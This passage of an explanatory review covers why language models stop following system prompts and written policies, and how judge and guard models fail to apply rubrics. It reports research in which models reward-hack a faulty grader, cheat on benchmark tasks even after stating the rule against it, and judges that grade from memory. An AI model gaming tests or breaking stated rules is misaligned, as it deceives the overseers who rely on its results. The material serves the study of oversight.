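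The method looks less reliable in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks to any answer that included its own test function, even an empty one, as long as the function ran without an error. They normally trained with a prompt describing a programmer, but for inoculation they used a prompt in favour of hacking. The table shows the rate of hacking under three test prompts and the share of problems the model actually solved under the programmer prompt.

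| Training | Hacking, programmer prompt | Hacking, no system prompt | Hacking, prompt forbidding it | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary | 49.8% | 41.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| Inoculation prompt | 42.7% | 23.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| General penalty on change | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.7% |
| Penalty on change to the default | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.2% |

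The model had never hacked before training, but after ordinary training, a system prompt that explicitly forbade hacking had no visible effect. This is a loss of steering on one rule. Inoculation helped somewhat, but its results varied a lot between runs, and it eliminated most of the improvement in real solutions. For reinforcement learning, Wichers and colleagues had suggested having the model write its answers under the ordinary prompt and adding the inoculation prompt only for the training update. That might work better, because the model wouldn't see an invitation to hack while it is exploring.

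The last row is the researchers' own remedy, persona-preserving regularisation. While the model trains under the programmer prompt, an extra term penalises it if its answers *without* any system prompt drift from those of the original model:

total loss = task loss + w × D( new model, no prompt ‖ original model, no prompt )

The general penalty in the row above also stopped the hacking, but it held back useful changes as well. The narrower penalty nearly eliminated hacking and kept most of the gain. It also worked under the programmer prompt, where nothing penalised hacking directly, perhaps because the model hardly ever found the hack and so wasn't rewarded for it. For a company that fine-tunes under one prompt, this looks like an easy precaution, provided the original model's default behaviour is worth preserving.

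### Fading within one conversation

A model can also stop following its system prompt partway through a conversation. This resembles absorption, but the model's weights don't change during the conversation, so nothing has been absorbed.

One cause is dilution. If a model attended equally to every token, a prompt of P tokens followed by t more would get P / (P + t) of its attention. For a 100-token prompt, that share falls to half after 100 more tokens and to 5% after 1,900.

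Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly the prompt's influence shrinks in real models. The title refers to black holes, which keep almost no trace of what fell into them. Xiang gave a model two different prompts followed by the same human-written text and compared the model's internal vectors as the text went on. Any remaining difference had to come from the prompts. It shrank roughly in proportion to

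t^(−α)

with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in most layers of trained Pythia and Qwen models. Each doubling of the text therefore removed about a third of what was left. Two unrelated sentences faded as fast as two sentences that differed by one word. Xiang also proves that, under certain assumptions, the difference must eventually shrink almost as fast as 1/t, but the guarantee only applies to texts far longer than any in the experiments.

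Training makes the trace fade faster beyond the first layers. In untrained networks of the same design, α was only about 0.2 to 0.5 in those layers. In a small Pythia model, the faster fading appeared within roughly the first billion tokens of training. The weights therefore help determine how long an instruction lasts in a conversation, even though they don't change during it.

Earlier turns in a conversation can also weaken the system prompt's effect. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations in which the user contradicts the system prompt, sometimes more than once. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to mark which role each token came from obeyed the system prompt in 26.8% of single-turn conflicts, but only 12.6% when there were earlier turns. The researchers think the earlier answers, written in the user's preferred format, set a pattern that the model continues. If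 so, in-context learning overrides the instruction. Earlier turns don't always have this effect, though. A version of Qwen3 8B trained to reason about which instruction has priority did slightly better with earlier turns (51.7%) than without them (47.6%).

Stronger models can also become less likely to follow a standing instruction as they work. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the start of each session, the agent read a configuration file with an instruction to begin every function with a short marker comment. The odds that it included the marker fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. At that rate, an agent that marked the first function 90% of the time would mark the eleventh about 83% of the time.

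The decline was uneven. Much of it came in the first three or four functions, and it appeared in only two of the three longer coding tasks. McMillan had not set out to test for it and found it while analysing the data. Making the file 20 times longer had no detectable effect on obedience, and neither did adding a second file that contradicted the instruction. If other text simply diluted the instruction, a longer file should have had some effect, though 500 lines may be little compared with all the code an agent reads and writes in a session.

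### What extra attention can and can't restore

If a prompt fades because it gets too little attention, giving it more should help. Xiang's remedy adds a bonus to the attention score of every prompt token:

s × log( length of the text so far / length of the prompt )

Attention shares depend on the exponential of the score, so s = 1 would fully cancel the dilution if attention were spread evenly across tokens. With s = 0.5, a 100-token prompt in a 1,600-token text gets four times its usual weight.

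Xiang tested this with the system prompt "answer only in French" and answers of 2,048 tokens. The bonus raised the share of answers entirely in French from 31% to 94% in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 84% to between 94% and 100% in a 1.5-billion-parameter version. With English-speaking users, the larger model stayed in French throughout 78% of eight-turn conversations without the bonus and up to 91% with it, but the difference could be chance because there were only 32 conversations per condition. A constant bonus worked about as well as one that grew with the text.

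A drawback of the extra attention was that the larger model often started talking about the instruction itself in the long single answers. The share of answers that did this in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

An instruction to write in French is also a favourable case, because every French sentence the model writes makes the next one more likely to be French. When Xiang let models write freely, the language of the original prompt was still recognisable from the text alone after 512 tokens, but its details and genre were not. A model may lose a rule such as "never mention our competitors" sooner, because text that follows the rule contains no sign of it.

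The remedy works only if the model can still use the instruction. The bonus only increases the instruction's share of attention, so it won't help if the value vectors no longer carry the relevant information or later layers no longer act on it.

The two-layer Omniglot network shows how this could happen. Once it had switched to context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), its label vectors no longer encoded the pairing in the context. Extra attention to the whole context would have raised every label's score equally, so the network would still have picked the memorised one. In Lee, Sohn and Lee's regression model, full fine-tuning removed the comparison between the examples and the new input, and attending more to the examples would not restore it.

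When a model can still follow a system instruction but the instruction has too little influence on its output, increasing that influence can work very well. The method in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* finds the attention heads in which the user's instruction contributes more to the next token than the system's does. In those heads, it enlarges the value vectors of the system's instruction and shrinks those of the user's. This raised Llama 3.1 70B from 4.9% to 92.0% on one set of conflicts. Since the method didn't change the model's weights, the model must already have been able to follow the system prompt.

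A developer whose model disobeys its system prompt can therefore narrow down the cause with two easy checks. If the model obeys in the first reply of a new conversation and slips later, the prompt's influence is fading. If it disobeys from the first reply, fading isn't the cause, and the developer can try boosting the instruction. If boosting restores obedience, the ability to follow the instruction is still in the weights. If it doesn't, the boost may have been too weak or in the wrong place, or the ability may be gone, in which case only more training will bring it back.

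## Oversight that depends on a model reading its instructions

Developers also use in-context oversight, which relies on text a model must read to keep a model within limits and check what it has done. They can give rules and reminders to the model that acts, such as a line telling a coding agent not to tamper with tests. They can also give a written policy or rubric to a model that judges, such as one that checks a chatbot's replies before customers see them.

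Whether a model is acting or judging, it has to let the text in its prompt override what it learned in training. An acting model has to obey a rule even if it has learned a more rewarding habit. A judge has to apply the policy in its prompt even where it would otherwise decide differently, and apply a clause that someone changed this morning as readily as one that is a year old. Training models to rank instructions helps when a user contradicts a developer, but here the instructions conflict with the model's weights.

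### Telling a model not to cheat

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 benchmark tasks with three different system prompts. The first had no instruction about cheating, the second had a plain instruction to solve the tasks legitimately, and the third had a strict instruction that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

| | No instruction | Plain instruction | Strict instruction |
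|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which models tried to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Tasks solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

A few sentences of text therefore removed about three-quarters of the attempts to cheat, and the models solved more tasks honestly. The effect varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65.2% of tasks without an instruction, more than any other model, and on none under the strict instruction. Grok 4.20's rate fell only from 52.2% to 43.5%. Under the strict instruction, 14 models never passed a task by cheating, and eight did so at least once. Each model tried each task only once per condition, so differences of up to about four tasks, including Grok's, could be due to chance.

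In seven cases under the strict instruction and one under the plain instruction, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it by cheating.

Kouremetis and colleagues compared prompts on models that were already trained, so their results can't show whether the models that still cheated had learned to do so in training. Zhao and colleagues' small Qwen model did learn to hack during training, from a faulty grader, and it kept hacking when its system prompt forbade it.

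### Judges that mark from memory

Developers often use a language model to check whether an answer matches a reference answer. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of human annotators on 50 examples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa measures how often two judges agree, corrected for how often they would agree by chance. It was 0.90 between the humans and 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.90 would mean about 95% agreement and 0.79 about 90%.

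In one disagreement, the question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The answer under review also said yes, but its advice came from a doctored passage that recommended putting motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o was supposed to decide whether the two answers matched, but it understandably marked this one wrong because the advice was harmful.

Fifty examples is a small sample. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to a flip test on 13 judges. They replaced the reference answer to each question with a wrong one, then showed the judge one answer that matched the old reference and another that matched the new one. The judge should accept whichever answer matches the reference in its prompt. The table gives accuracy on science questions, with replacements drawn at random from answers of the same type.

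| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

When the reference is replaced, a judge that rejected everything would score 50%, and one that graded purely from memory would score zero. Llama scored 36.2%, so it must have accepted the old answer at least 28% of the time, even though the reference in its prompt contradicted it.

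The judges did understand the task, since the gap almost disappeared when the replacement matched what a judge already believed. Stronger instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

GPT-4o lost 22 points even when the replacements were plausible, which gives a judge less reason to suspect a mistake than the absurd references that random replacement can produce. Sun and colleagues suspected from GPT-5.2's results on other tasks that the bias might be worse in stronger models. GPT-5's small losses here are evidence against that, at least for simple factual questions.

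### Reading a policy or having it trained in

A safety classifier flags harmful messages and answers. To build a traditional one, developers label thousands of examples according to a policy and train the classifier on the labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier is never given the policy. It has to infer the policy from the examples, and developers have to retrain it whenever the policy changes.

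OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which have 20 and 120 billion parameters, instead receive the policy along with the content and reason about whether the content breaks it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test with several policies in the prompt, where a model succeeds on an input only if it labels it correctly under every policy. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of inputs, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 32.5% for the model it was built from. But OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better.

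Reading a policy also takes more compute. In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of its total compute to safety reasoning. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) reduced the compute needed by training a 4-billion-parameter guard model to do most of its reasoning in ten internal vectors instead of written words. It ran about 11 times as fast as a model of the same size that reasoned in text.

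A model that reads its policy has an advantage when the policy changes. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model reached 90% accuracy on Wikipedia's vandalism policy without retraining. That is encouraging, but Wikipedia's idea of vandalism is close to the ordinary one, so the model could have done well partly by using what it already knew.

Classifiers with fixed categories do much worse on custom rules. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a 4-billion-parameter classifier, on DynaBench, a collection of conversations with user-defined policies. The classifier missed 98% of the violations.

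### Guards that need a policy but miss its clauses

A classifier with the policy in its prompt may not apply every rule. Li and colleagues tested this by taking content that broke a policy and removing only the rule it broke, which changed the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". They also tested whether reordering the rules, which should make no difference, affected accuracy.

| Guard | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, rules reordered | Verdict changed after the rule was removed |
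|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 64% |
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 82% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 36% |

DynaGuard's developers trained it specifically to apply custom policies. It was the most accurate of the three on the original policies but the worst at detecting that the relevant rule was missing. It still depended on having a policy. When Li and colleagues removed all the rules, its F1 score, which here balances missed violations against false alarms, fell from 56.6% to below 6%. This resembles context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), where a network needs its context but doesn't use the pairings in it.

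Li and colleagues conclude that training on policies eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about them. They may be right, but they compared it with a smaller Qwen model rather than the model its developers had started from. Some of the remaining rules may also have seemed to cover the same content.

Long policies cause a different problem. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name exactly which rules a conversation had broken. With about 16 independent rules, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got the whole list right 38.6% of the time. With about 29 rules, including exceptions and conditions, it managed only 2.0%. When the model was asked about one rule at a time and given the other rules that affected it, it scored 46.5% on the shorter policies and 42.3% on the longer ones. The model could apply most of the rules but couldn't keep track of them all at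 once.

GPT-5.5 scored higher on the full policies, at 54.0% and 35.3%. But when Zhang and colleagues rewrote the policies around invented concepts, its score fell to 12.9%, and asking about one rule at a time didn't help. The rewritten policies were also somewhat longer, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop.

### A rubric with one clause reversed

Suppose a company uses a judge model to check its support chatbot's replies against a rubric of 20 clauses. For months it has trained the judge on human verdicts, always with the same rubric in the prompt. Under clause 7, a reply fails if it offers a refund without a manager's approval. The company then changes its refund rules and rewrites clause 7 to allow such replies, leaving the other 19 clauses unchanged.

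The judge may never have needed the rubric during training, because the verdicts alone could teach it which replies fail. Goyal and colleagues found that models rely less on their context after training on examples where it is redundant. What a judge sees in training also affects what it can use later. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports that judges fine-tuned with reference answers did poorly without them, and vice versa.

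Average agreement could hide the problem. Suppose clause 7 decides the verdict on 30 of every 1,000 replies. Judge A reads the rubric but misjudges 4% of each kind of reply. Judge B has memorised the old rubric and applies it perfectly.

| | Agreement before the change | Agreement after the change | Agreement on clause 7 replies after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A (reads) | 96% | 96% | 96% |
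| Judge B (remembers) | 100% | 97% | 0% |

If the company looks only at average agreement, it will prefer judge B, which gets every reply affected by the new rule wrong.

A flip test on clause 7 would expose this. The company collects replies whose correct verdict depends only on clause 7 and shows each one to the judge twice, once with the old rubric and once with the new one. The judge succeeds on a reply only if both verdicts are right. If judge A's mistakes are independent, it succeeds on about 92% of replies. Judge B marks every reply as failing under both rubrics, so it never succeeds, although half of its verdicts are right. A judge that guessed at random would succeed on 25%.

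*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested image classifiers by pairing the same image with a policy that allowed it and a policy that blocked it, and gave credit only when the classifier got both right. One specialised classifier, GuardReasoner-VL 3B, had an F1 score of 59.2% but a paired score of only 3.2%. If half the cases are violations, a classifier that ignores the policy and flags everything gets an F1 score of 67% and a paired score of zero. Even Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the existing models tested, had a paired score of only 50.6%.

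The company should also reword clause 7 without changing its meaning. If the judge's verdicts change, it may be reacting to unfamiliar wording instead of the rule. If the judge fails the flip test, the company can repeat the test with clause 7 as the only rule in the prompt. Success would suggest that the other clauses had kept the judge from applying clause 7, as with gpt-oss-safeguard, while failure would suggest that the judge was relying on what it learned in training. Deleting the whole rubric would be less informative, as DynaGuard's results show.

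### Training a judge on rules that change

The company could instead make the rubric necessary during training, much as Snell and colleagues did when they mixed their tasks and texts. Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs in which one policy blocks an image and another allows it. They added a penalty for each pair:

max(0, m − [s(unsafe | blocking policy) − s(unsafe | allowing policy)])

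Here, s is the model's score for the answer "unsafe". The penalty is zero only if the blocking policy raises that score by at least the margin m. A model that ignores the policy gives the same score both times, so its penalty is the full m.

The paired score rose from 4.8% to 72.1% over the training process. Before the stage that used the penalty, the model's average F1 score was 72.9%. Training with the penalty raised it to 76.9%, while training on the same kind of examples without the penalty lowered it to 59.2%. But the final model scored 86.8% on policies like those in its training data and only 67.0% on new ones, so it had learned some policies better than it had learned to read policies in general.

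Similar training works for guards that check AI agents. Feng and colleagues changed either what the policy permitted or what the agent did, and kept the other the same. Starting from Qwen3Guard, they raised accuracy on their own test from 59.0% to 89.3%, but the new guard scored 71.8% on DynaBench, below DynaGuard 8B's 80.1%. *SingGuard* (2026), by a team at Ant Group, used edited rules with recalculated labels, and its guard reached 74.2% accuracy under changing policies, compared with 64.7% for an ordinary Qwen model.

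### The case for trained-in rules

Rules in the weights have advantages that training a model to read policies does not provide. Nobody can leave them out of the prompt by mistake. Kouremetis and colleagues' models tried to cheat on a third of their tasks when they had no instruction not to, and all three of Li and colleagues' guards correctly flagged almost nothing without a policy. A long document also can't crowd out a trained-in rule or push it far back in a conversation.

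A model that takes its rules from text may also be easier to mislead with other text. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make a model write a phrase that its system message prohibited. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the model it was built from. The test used ordinary chat, which OpenAI doesn't recommend for the safeguard models, so it may not predict how they behave as classifiers, although the content they review can also contain instructions.

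Training therefore suits rules that rarely change and that nobody should be able to switch off, while a written policy suits rules that a company expects to revise. OpenAI uses both, training its main reasoning models on its safety policies and adding separate classifiers. For biology and self-harm, small trained classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and a slower model then checks it against a written policy. This saves compute, but an edit to the policy affects only what the small classifiers pass on. If OpenAI prohibited something that those classifiers weren't trained to pick out, the slower model might read the new rule correctly but never receive the content it applies to.
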